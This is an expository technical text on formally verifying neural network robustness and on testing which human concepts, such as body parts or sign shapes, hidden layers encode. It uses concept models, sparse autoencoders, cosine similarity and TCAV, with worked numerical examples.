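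The results for the traffic-sign classifiers were much worse. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 questions about them, even at the smallest radius. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the questions, so at most nine of the 45 robustness claims can be true. Vibecheck found counterexamples for 22 and PyRAT for one.

These networks use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1, instead of the more common ReLU. This probably makes both tasks harder, because straight lines bound a jump loosely, and the slope is zero away from the jump, so an ordinary gradient search has no direction to follow.

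### How a proof can be wrong

For most hard questions, nobody knows the right answer, so a bug that makes a verifier wrongly report "proved" can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs using networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else. These 206 planted counterexamples revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

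Every instance of this benchmark in the previous year's competition had a counterexample, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains, so a verifier could avoid mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also included true properties, and five tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each proved 14 of them. The winner solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but the winner's only recorded error came on this benchmark, and the penalty put Vibecheck ahead there.

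The competition's error counts include both false proofs and claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate's 955 errors are an extreme case. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. SobolBox can report false proofs even when it works as designed, because it samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation, although the true range may be wider.

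Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers on 225 instances that are robust by construction. In one type, hidden units come in pairs such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x), with x between −1 and 1. Either unit can be zero, but their inputs always add up to 0.2, so the larger of the two outputs is at least 0.1. A verifier that considers the units separately can't derive this bound and has to split the problem into cases. PyRAT solved all 14 instances of this type, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

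Several verifiers wrongly reported that some robust instances were not robust, many of them because the programs tolerate small numerical errors. In one test, the researchers calculated a network's exact radius and set ε to 0.999 times that value. For the two-input example, this gives ε = 0.314685 and a smallest margin of about 0.0006. A program that accepts inputs up to 0.001 outside the ball can reach a margin of −0.0014 and report a counterexample that lies outside the ball.

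In a separate test, with radii slightly larger than the exact value, a popular verifier made a more dangerous error. It reported proofs of robustness for networks that were not robust, because of a bug in how it handled properties with several alternatives. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

Earlier editions of the competition tolerated counterexamples that slightly broke the conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly. If its output missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to penalise tools that reported a proof.

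Some tolerance is hard to avoid because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the network's output near a class boundary can depend on the machine. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose such rounding errors, where 3% of verifiers' answers were wrong. A verifier can guard against these errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under rounding on an ordinary processor, but they don't promise this for graphics processors, which are faster.

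The general remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a separate program can check. For the two-input network at ε = 0.3, the certificate would contain the split on z₂ and the calculations that give 0.03 and 0.53. The checker could repeat these calculations with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found them. The checker would still have to be correct, but it can be much shorter than a verifier. However, a proof with a million cases needs a very long certificate.

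A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. On other benchmarks, ACT had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The transformer benchmark excludes nearly all the instances with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. All 200 proofs may be correct, but without certificates the competition results can't confirm them.

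### Towards language models

Large language models pose a further problem because their inputs are texts of varying length. These models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. It argues that practical proofs need sets of inputs with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

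Another approach is to limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this suits language models poorly. The limits overestimate the possible change more with each layer, and they prevent attention from concentrating sharply on one token, which some tasks require.

Bound propagation can avoid checking an enormous number of texts individually by working with the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The verifier checks all vectors within a small distance of those for a given text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA this way. CORA encloses the possible values in zonotopes, shapes made by stretching and shearing a box, and checks whether the final shape overlaps the forbidden outputs. To handle large networks, such methods usually leave some true properties unproved.

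*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether findings about attention on a single text also hold for all nearby vectors. The proofs cover attention in the first two of the model's 12 layers, but not the text it produces. CROWN gave better bounds than intervals on small models but worse ones on GPT-2, so a method that works well on small networks may not work as well on larger ones.

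Even a proof for a whole language model would have the same weakness as the safeNLP boxes, because a ball of vectors contains points that don't correspond to any text and may leave out paraphrases.

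## Finding human concepts in the hidden layers

Testers can look for "arm" in the pedestrian detector's hidden layers by training a concept model, which predicts from a layer's activations where an image shows an arm. The detector stays unchanged. Testers don't need to know beforehand what any hidden unit stands for, because the concept model learns from images with labelled arms.

### Training a linear concept model

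The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a concept and decide what counts as an example, such as whether a sleeve is part of an arm.
2. Collect images and mark the pixels that show the concept.
3. Choose a hidden layer, run the network on the images and record the layer's activations.
4. Train the concept model to predict the marks from the activations, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
5. Compare its predictions with the marks on new images.

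Marking pixels by hand is slow, so Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, generated the markings from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for people's joints and facial features. Their program drew thick lines along arms and legs, and circles around eyes, wrists and ankles, all 5% as wide as the person's estimated height. For an adult 1.75 metres tall, an "eye" label is about 9 centimetres across, so it includes the area around the eye.

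A convolutional layer applies a set of filters at each position of a coarse grid, and each filter gives one number per position. With K filters, the activations at one position are a list a₁, …, a_K. A linear concept model gives each filter a weight and adds a constant b:

s = w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then turns the score s into a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, and training gives the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1. A position with activations (2, 1) has a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a confidence of 0.88 in "arm". A position with activations (1, 3) has a score of −2 and a confidence of 0.12. The confidence is 0.5 along the straight line 2a₁ − a₂ − 1 = 0, which divides the latent space into an "arm" side and a "no arm" side. With more filters, the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space into two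 half-spaces. The weight vector, here (2, −1), is the concept vector for "arm". It is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the "arm" side.

Schwalbe prefers linear models because a complex model could introduce errors of its own into a safety check. A complex model might also learn to recognise arms itself from activations that merely preserve the picture, which would reveal little about the detector. But a linear model can miss a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

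### From single filters to masks

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a single filter that matches a concept. For each filter, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of activations exceed. It then marks the positions above the threshold and compares them with the image regions labelled with the concept.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that networks must combine filters to represent many concepts, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts. They trained linear models on combinations of filters and tested them on 682 concepts with pixel labels. On average, the combinations matched the labelled regions better than the best single filter, and up to four times as well for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, scores were highest with 8 filters for materials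 and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. Their linear classifier uses a layer's entire output for an image, with a separate weight for each filter at each position. For a layer with 256 filters on a 50 by 50 grid, this means 640,000 weights, and the classifier detects only whether the concept is present, not where. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec uses the same 256 weights at every position, which is called a 1×1 convolution. This produces a mask, a coarse map of confidences that software enlarges to the size of the image. A version of Net2Vec for whole images averages each filter's activations over all positions before applying the linear model. This version suits "octagonal", which is a property of the whole sign.

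Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to object detectors. The original method keeps only each filter's highest activations. Finding the exact cut-off requires all of that filter's activations at once, which takes too much memory for large images. Schwalbe left this step out and found that the scores for body parts changed by less than 0.01%.

A 1×1 convolution can fail if one position covers too little of the image. In a small traffic-sign classifier, each position in the third layer depended on at most 18 by 18 pixels, and mostly on a smaller area within them. The digits on speed-limit signs were 12 by 18 pixels, and Schwalbe could not distinguish a 3 from a 5 using any single position. Giving the concept model a window of 4 by 3 positions solved the problem. In larger networks, wider windows did not help significantly.

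### Set intersection over union

The usual score for a mask is set IoU ("set intersection over union"). It is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts are totals over all test images.

Suppose the first image has 10 labelled arm pixels, and the concept model marks 8 pixels, 6 of them correctly. The intersection is 6 and the union is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12. The second image has 4 labelled pixels, and the model marks 6, 1 of them correctly. The intersection is 1 and the union is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. The set IoU is (6 + 1)/(12 + 9), or 0.33.

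Large regions dominate this score. A nearby pedestrian's arm may cover a hundred times as many pixels as a distant one's, so a concept model can score well while missing most distant arms. Fong and Vedaldi calculate the score only on images that contain the concept, as do Schwalbe and colleagues, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly detects arms in images of empty streets.

### Loss, threshold and calibration

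Few pixels in a typical photograph belong to an arm, so a concept model can label most pixels correctly while almost never predicting "arm". Schwalbe and colleagues compared three loss functions for training concept models on Mask R-CNN, a public object detector. Ordinary cross-entropy weights all pixels equally, balanced cross-entropy gives more weight to the rare concept pixels, and Dice loss directly rewards overlap with the labelled region. The figures below are averages over five body parts.

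| Loss | Set IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | Set IoU at the best threshold | Largest calibration error | Largest calibration error after Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| Dice | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.621 | 0.451 |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 0.047 | 0.115 | 0.879 | 0.772 |

The threshold is the confidence above which a pixel counts as part of the concept. For models trained with cross-entropy on Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe found that the best threshold ranged from 0.16 for ankles to 0.32 for eyes. Testers should choose the threshold using images they leave out of the final score.

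To measure calibration, testers group pixels by the model's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of pixels that show the concept. The largest calibration error is the largest of these differences. Cross-entropy is the best choice if testers can tune the threshold. Dice loss gives better masks at a threshold of 0.5, but its confidences are much less reliable, which matters if a rule uses them as degrees of truth.

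A Laplace approximation can make the confidences more realistic. Training produces a single set of weights, although other sets may fit the examples almost as well. The approximation describes the plausible weights with a normal distribution around the trained ones. This distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. It gives the score s a variance v, and a standard formula then replaces s with s/√(1 + πv/8). For a score of 2 and a variance of 4, this lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.78. The calculation takes little compute because the concept model has few weights. For models trained with cross-entropy, however, the improvement in the table is small.

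### Choosing a layer and averaging several runs

A concept may seem absent if the tester looks in the wrong layer. In DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, Schwalbe measured a set IoU of 0.42 for legs in a late layer but 0.12 in an early one. The figures for eyes were 0.35 and 0.10. Testers therefore train a concept model on each of several layers and keep the best.

Schwalbe reports that small body parts tend to be clearest in earlier layers than large ones. The results for Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, only partly support this. In both networks, eyes are clearest in an earlier layer than arms, but wrists are clearest in the same layer as arms.

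Two training runs for the same concept can produce noticeably different vectors. Kim and colleagues discard a concept if its vectors vary too much, assuming that the network doesn't encode it. Schwalbe objects that a few unusual examples can also cause this variation by tilting the decision boundary, and instead averages the vectors from different runs.

The vectors need to have the same length before averaging. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 9 doesn't move the boundary but makes the model more confident. If one run gives the vector (1, 0) and another gives (0, 9), their plain average is (0.5, 4.5), which points almost entirely in the second run's direction. Schwalbe first divides each run's weights and constant by the length of its weight vector. The average is then (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two directions. The averaged models performed at least as well as the single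 runs on average, and often slightly better. Rescaling changes the confidences, so testers have to calibrate the averaged model again.

### Body parts in two object detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues measured these scores for concept models trained with cross-entropy:

| Concept | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet D1, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, best threshold |
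|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

If the concept model misses as many pixels as it wrongly marks, the fraction of marked pixels that are correct is 2j/(1 + j), where j is the set IoU. This fraction is about 60% for eyes in Mask R-CNN and 13% for wrists in EfficientDet D1.

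The scores are low partly because small errors at the edges greatly reduce set IoU. If the labelled region is a 3 by 3 pixel square and the model marks the 5 by 5 square around it, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. The hidden layers' grids are coarse, and the labels are rough lines and circles, so even a concept model that located every arm could score well below 1.

The scores are still better than guesswork. If wrists cover 1% of the pixels, marking every pixel gives a score of 0.01, and marking pixels at random does no better on average. The results therefore support the claim that both detectors encode something related to each body part and its rough location. Both detectors had the same kind of labels, so their scores can be compared, and Mask R-CNN scored higher for all five parts. But the masks are too inaccurate to measure the size of an arm, and an empty wrist mask is poor evidence that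 an image shows no wrist.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is designed from the start with a layer that has one unit for each concept, and the later layers compute the answer from these units. A traffic-sign classifier of this kind would first estimate "red" and "octagonal", then derive "stop sign" from them. It has to use the named units to reach its answer, whereas a concept model added afterwards may find information that the network never uses. However, Schwalbe notes that this approach changes the network's design and training, so it can't help check a network that already exists.

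Training a bottleneck model usually requires concept labels for many images. Some methods obtain concepts from language models or from vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two examples. LaBo uses the language model GPT-3 to write sentences that describe each class, then selects a varied set that helps tell the classes apart. VLG-CBM uses object detectors that search an image for things described in words.

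The quality of such labels varies widely. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares them with expert labels, using precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the model finds). The best model exceeded 90% on both measures for bird photographs with 112 concepts. The best model was somewhat above 67% on celebrity portraits and barely reached 30% on simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. This is probably because the models had seen more captioned pictures of some concepts than of others. Anyone using these models to label "octagonal" should therefore check a sample by hand.

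Another approach is to name directions that a program has already found. *CFM* (2026) tests this by using GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose AI model, to check whether the ten concepts that a method names for a COCO photograph appear in it. A vocabulary of common objects could score well by luck, so the test also includes ten random names from each method's vocabulary. CFM's chosen names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than its random ones.

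### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without any labels. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant,

where each d is a learned direction in latent space. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the numbers in z at or near zero. The hope is that each remaining number, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. This could reveal something that no one thought to test, such as a feature for street lamps. But nothing guarantees a feature for "arm". The autoencoder may split a concept among several features or merge concepts that often occur together.

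In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with human labels for birds and everyday objects. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, they selected up to three features that together best matched the labels. On CLIP's activations, all four kinds scored well below linear models trained with labels on the same activations. A supervised concept model is therefore the better choice for a concept that the tester can name in advance.

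A feature may also match a concept only because it responds to something that often appears with it, such as water in pictures of ducks. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. For one common type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the labels, but once the autoencoder exceeded a fairly small size, its features responded less reliably to the edits.

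An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations accurately without learning features that people can understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and data set. The reconstructions captured between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the features were understandable, they had one AI model caption small patches of each image. A language model then used the captions to guess what a feature responded to and to predict its activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

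Some of these low correlations may be due to poor captions rather than meaningless features. In a survey on two features, the language model's scores per image correlated with people's at 0.62, but the survey covered only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

The features an autoencoder finds can depend on the random seed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents ConSDL, an alternative whose features vary less between training runs. A classifier limited to one or five features performed about as well with ConSDL's features as with those of the best autoencoders.

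### What a low score can mean

If a concept model for "arm" gets a set IoU of only 0.05, the detector may not encode arms, but Schwalbe and colleagues note that poor training or biased examples can also produce faulty masks. In their comparison of losses, concept models trained with balanced cross-entropy had an average score of 0.047 at a threshold of 0.5, and a tester might have concluded that Mask R-CNN had learned almost nothing about body parts. With Dice loss, the score for the same detector was 0.263.

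| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The layer doesn't encode the concept | The same procedure and images work on another network, and the same procedure finds other concepts in this layer |
| Poor training of the concept model | The score rises with a different loss, longer training or another random start |
| Biased concept data | The score is high on images like the training examples and low on others |

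A useful first control is to train a concept model for "person" on a late layer of the detector. The detector already detects people, so if this model fails, the procedure is probably at fault. If "person" works but "arm" fails in every layer, even with several losses and random starts, the detector may lack the concept. It may also encode arms in a way that a linear model can't detect. A small nonlinear model could help show this.

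To measure how high a score can be without any real connection between activations and concept, the tester pairs each image's activations with the arm labels of another image, then trains and tests as before. If the score with the correct labels is no higher, the concept model has found no such connection. In a similar control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among image patches. The average correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the original result depended on the captions' content.

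Testers can check how much of a concept model's score comes from the network's training by comparing it with the score on an untrained network. They keep the same network design, set the weights at random and train the concept model again. Even random filters respond to colours, so "red" may be easy to find in an untrained traffic-sign classifier. If the score is no higher for the trained classifier, the result is no evidence that the classifier has learned the concept.

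Such controls can also expose a bad measure. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one, a popular measure of the consistency of a feature's images hardly changed, and another measure rose. The response to edited images fell to nearly zero, as it should. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a classifier could use five features. Good classification from a few features is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found real concepts.

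Testing with random labels or an untrained network does not reveal biased examples. If all the labelled arms are bare, the concept model may learn "skin" and miss people in coats, yet still score well on test images from the same collection. Schwalbe's labels have a known bias of this kind, because the program estimates a person's height from typical body proportions and makes the regions too large for children. Testers can find such problems by scoring children and adults separately against hand-drawn labels, or by editing a sleeve onto a bare arm and checking whether the mask disappears.

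## Checking how concepts are arranged inside the network

With a vector for each concept, testers can check how a hidden layer arranges what it encodes. There are three tests:

- Encoding: can a concept model find "arm" in the pedestrian detector's hidden layers?
- Similarity: do similar concepts, such as "arm" and "leg", have similar vectors?
- Invariance: does the vector for "arm" stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the person's distance from the camera?

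### Concept scores and detection performance

The encoding test uses the set IoU of the concept model in its best layer. If detectors rely on body parts to find people, better detectors might also have higher concept scores. To look into this, Schwalbe compared two copies of the object detector SSD. One had learned from KI-A, a collection of computer-generated street scenes, and the other from A2D2, Audi's collection of real driving images. The best set IoU for each body part was:

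| Body part | Detector trained on KI-A | Detector trained on A2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Eye | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Arm | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Ankle | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Nose | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wrist | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Schwalbe concludes that concept quality correlates positively with detection performance, but a caption in the thesis contradicts this. The KI-A detector's concept scores are about 1.5 times as high on average as the A2D2 detector's. Yet according to the caption above these numbers, the A2D2 detector has the higher detection score, also by a factor of about 1.5. If the caption is correct, the better detector encodes body parts less well. The results would fit the conclusion if the two names are swapped in the caption, but Schwalbe's discussion doesn't say which detector is better.

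Even if the direction were clear, two detectors could not establish a correlation. If concept quality had nothing to do with detection, the better detector would still have the higher concept scores half the time. The six body parts are not independent tests, because they were all measured in the same two networks. The training images also differed, which alone could have affected both scores.

### Cosine similarity

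The usual measure of similarity between two concept vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer has three filters, and the concept vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "arm", (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "leg" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "eye". All three have length 1. The cosine between arm and leg is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees. Between arm and eye it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, an angle of 69 degrees. So the layer passes the test "arm is more similar to leg than to eye".

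Whether a cosine of 0.36 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so 0.36 is unremarkable. In a layer with 256 filters it is about 0.06, so 0.36 would be almost six standard deviations above zero.

Concept vectors in a real model can be much more similar to each other than random directions are. *From Stories to Features* (2026) gives cosines for 1,036 concepts in the language model Qwen3-8B. The vector for "warmth vs coldness" has a cosine of 0.943 with "empathy vs indifference" and a median cosine of 0.163 with all the other concepts. Cosines between random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.016, so even this median is about ten standard deviations from zero.

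A stricter baseline uses vectors built by the same procedure from meaningless examples. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) builds each of these "pseudo-concepts" from 90 randomly chosen texts. In the language models it examines, the vector for a mathematical concept has a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 with the vector for the same concept in the next layer. The pseudo-concepts give the same values, so these cosines alone are not evidence of a stable concept.

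Noise can also make similar concepts look different. To measure it, testers can split the examples of arms in half and train a vector on each half. If these two vectors have a cosine of only 0.7, a cosine of 0.65 between "arm" and "leg" may mean the concepts are nearly as similar as the noise allows.

### Body parts in three networks

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) compared vectors for five body parts in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. The vectors for limbs were more similar to each other than to the vector for eyes, with arms most similar to hands and legs to feet. No cosine similarity was negative, which is consistent with no body part ruling out another.

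With random vectors, "hand" would be nearest to "arm" one time in four, and "foot" would be nearest to "leg" equally often, so finding both patterns in several networks is unlikely to be luck. But the labels may explain part of the result. The arm and hand labels overlap at the wrist, so some pixels served as examples of both, and even an untrained network might give the two concepts similar vectors. Arms and legs share no such pixels, so their similarity is better evidence, although an untrained network would be a useful control there too.

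In the later layers, the directions for the body parts were less similar to each other, and the concept models performed better. A high cosine is not good in itself, because a linear model could not tell an arm from a leg if "arm" and "leg" had exactly the same direction.

### Near and distant people

To test for invariance, Schwalbe sorted people in COCO photographs by their estimated height relative to the image. "Far" people were 0.2 to 0.38 times as tall as the image, "middle" people up to 0.71 times and "close" people up to 1.33 times, so some didn't fit in the picture. If the networks encode the legs of close and far people differently, concept models trained on one group should differ from those trained on another.

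The vectors for single size groups mostly resembled the vector for all sizes. In the best layers, their cosine similarity to it was above 0.7, and the "far" vector differed from it most. Between groups, the vectors for far and close people were the least similar, but Schwalbe describes even their similarity as high. Training on a single group sometimes lowered the score on that group, which suggests that the networks encode body parts of different sizes partly in the same way.

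This is good evidence against entirely separate encodings, but weaker evidence that size has no effect. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Finding out how much of this comes from size would require comparing it with the angle between vectors trained on random groups of people. Schwalbe also tested one concept model on each size group and found differences no larger than expected, given that set IoU penalizes errors on small regions more heavily. Because some difference was already expected, a moderate bias against distant people could have gone unnoticed.

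Even with a shared encoding, a detector may miss distant people more often than near ones. A distant arm may cover so few pixels that the layer barely responds to it, even if the response has the right direction. Comparing miss rates by distance tests this directly.

Schwalbe also suggests checking that the vectors for a relevant and an irrelevant concept, such as "person" and "street lamp", are orthogonal. This test is too easy to pass, because almost any two unrelated directions in a large layer are nearly orthogonal. Even a "street lamp" vector that can't detect street lamps would pass. Testers should first confirm that the vector detects street lamps in new images.

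### How cosines depend on coordinates

Two networks can compute the same function but have different cosines between their concept vectors. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The unit's activations become ten times as large, so a concept model needs only a tenth of the weight on that unit. Rescaling the third unit in the example above this way changes the "eye" vector to (0, 0.6, 0.08) and raises its cosine with "arm" from 0.36 to 0.59.

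Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted more general changes of this kind into trained networks. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' hidden activations changed by an average of 0.13 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 photographs. In both cases, roughly two of an image's ten nearest neighbours changed.

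Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a network's representations should hold for every version of the network that computes the same function. The changes that preserve the function depend on the layer. Testers can reduce the effect of arbitrary coordinates by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then checking whether "arm" is still nearer to "leg" than to "eye". Repeating the test on separately trained networks, as Schwalbe did, also helps, because arbitrary coordinates would be unlikely to give the same order each time.

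The zero point also matters when testers compare activations directly. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.995. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends subtracting the mean first.

There are also two kinds of concept vector, which can give opposite results. One consists of a classifier's weights, as in Schwalbe's studies. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the other, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Suppose an arm adds (1, 0) to the activations and a leg adds (1, 0.1). These two vectors have a cosine of 0.995. A classifier that responds to arms but ignores legs needs weights such as (1, −10), and one that responds to legs but ignores arms needs (0, 10). These weight vectors have a cosine of −0.995. *How Many Features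 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a similar example with the features "cat" and "happy". The directions in which they change the activations are not orthogonal, but linear models can still read out each feature perfectly, because each model's weights are orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Testers should therefore choose the kind of vector they need and not compare one kind with the other.

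### Concepts that a network encodes but does not use

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a representation forms and whether the network uses it. A concept model can only show whether the representation forms.

For the second, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in a concept's direction. If f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, h(f(x)) is the score for the class and v is the concept vector with length 1, the sensitivity is

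S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h lists how steeply the score rises with each activation. If the gradient of a "person" score is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the score's sensitivity to the "arm" vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.7, so a small step towards "arm" raises the score. If the gradient is (0, 0, 1), the sensitivity is 0, even if a concept model can find every arm. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.8 if 80 of 100 pedestrian images have one.

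A random vector also gives a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues train the concept vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against different random images. They accept a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. But the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it can be 1 for a concept that hardly affects the output.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote captions onto pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much a network relied on the picture itself. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people also tried to judge how much a network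 relied on the picture, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most. They were right only 52% of the time.

A more direct test is an intervention, in which testers change the activations and run the rest of the network. In one well-known case, researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write about the bridge. To find out whether the pedestrian detector uses "arm", a tester could remove the arm component from the activations a:

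a′ = a − (a · v)v

If the activations are (2, 1, 0), then a · v is 2.2 and the result is (0.24, −0.32, 0). This intervention has two problems. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so the later layers receive a kind of input that never occurred in training. The change also lowers the score for "leg" from 2.0 to −0.11, because the vectors for "arm" and "leg" are so similar. If the detector now misses the person, the cause could be the missing arm, the missing leg or the unnatural activations. Removing a random component of the same size helps to rule out the unnatural activations.

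### Mixed concepts and disagreement between layers

TCAV has the same difficulty with similar vectors. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training networks on three versions of a dataset of computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the cosine similarity between the vectors was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors computed repeatedly for the same concept.

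In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour was irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The high score came from the overlap between the vectors.

The traffic-sign classifier is likely to have this problem, because nearly every octagonal sign in its training data is also red. A vector for "octagonal" trained on such signs may partly represent "red". Testers can add pictures of grey octagons and red circles to the concept data and retrain the vectors. If the vectors for "octagonal" and "red" then separate, the original examples caused the overlap. If they remain similar, the classifier may not distinguish the two features well, and it might misclassify a faded stop sign.

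Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for the same concept in different layers can have different effects. In one network, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when measured in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although concept models recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. They measured this disagreement with a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of influence, 0.5 if a quarter disagree with the rest, and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, but was 0.5 or lower for 14% of concept-class pairs. They therefore recommend testing several layers.

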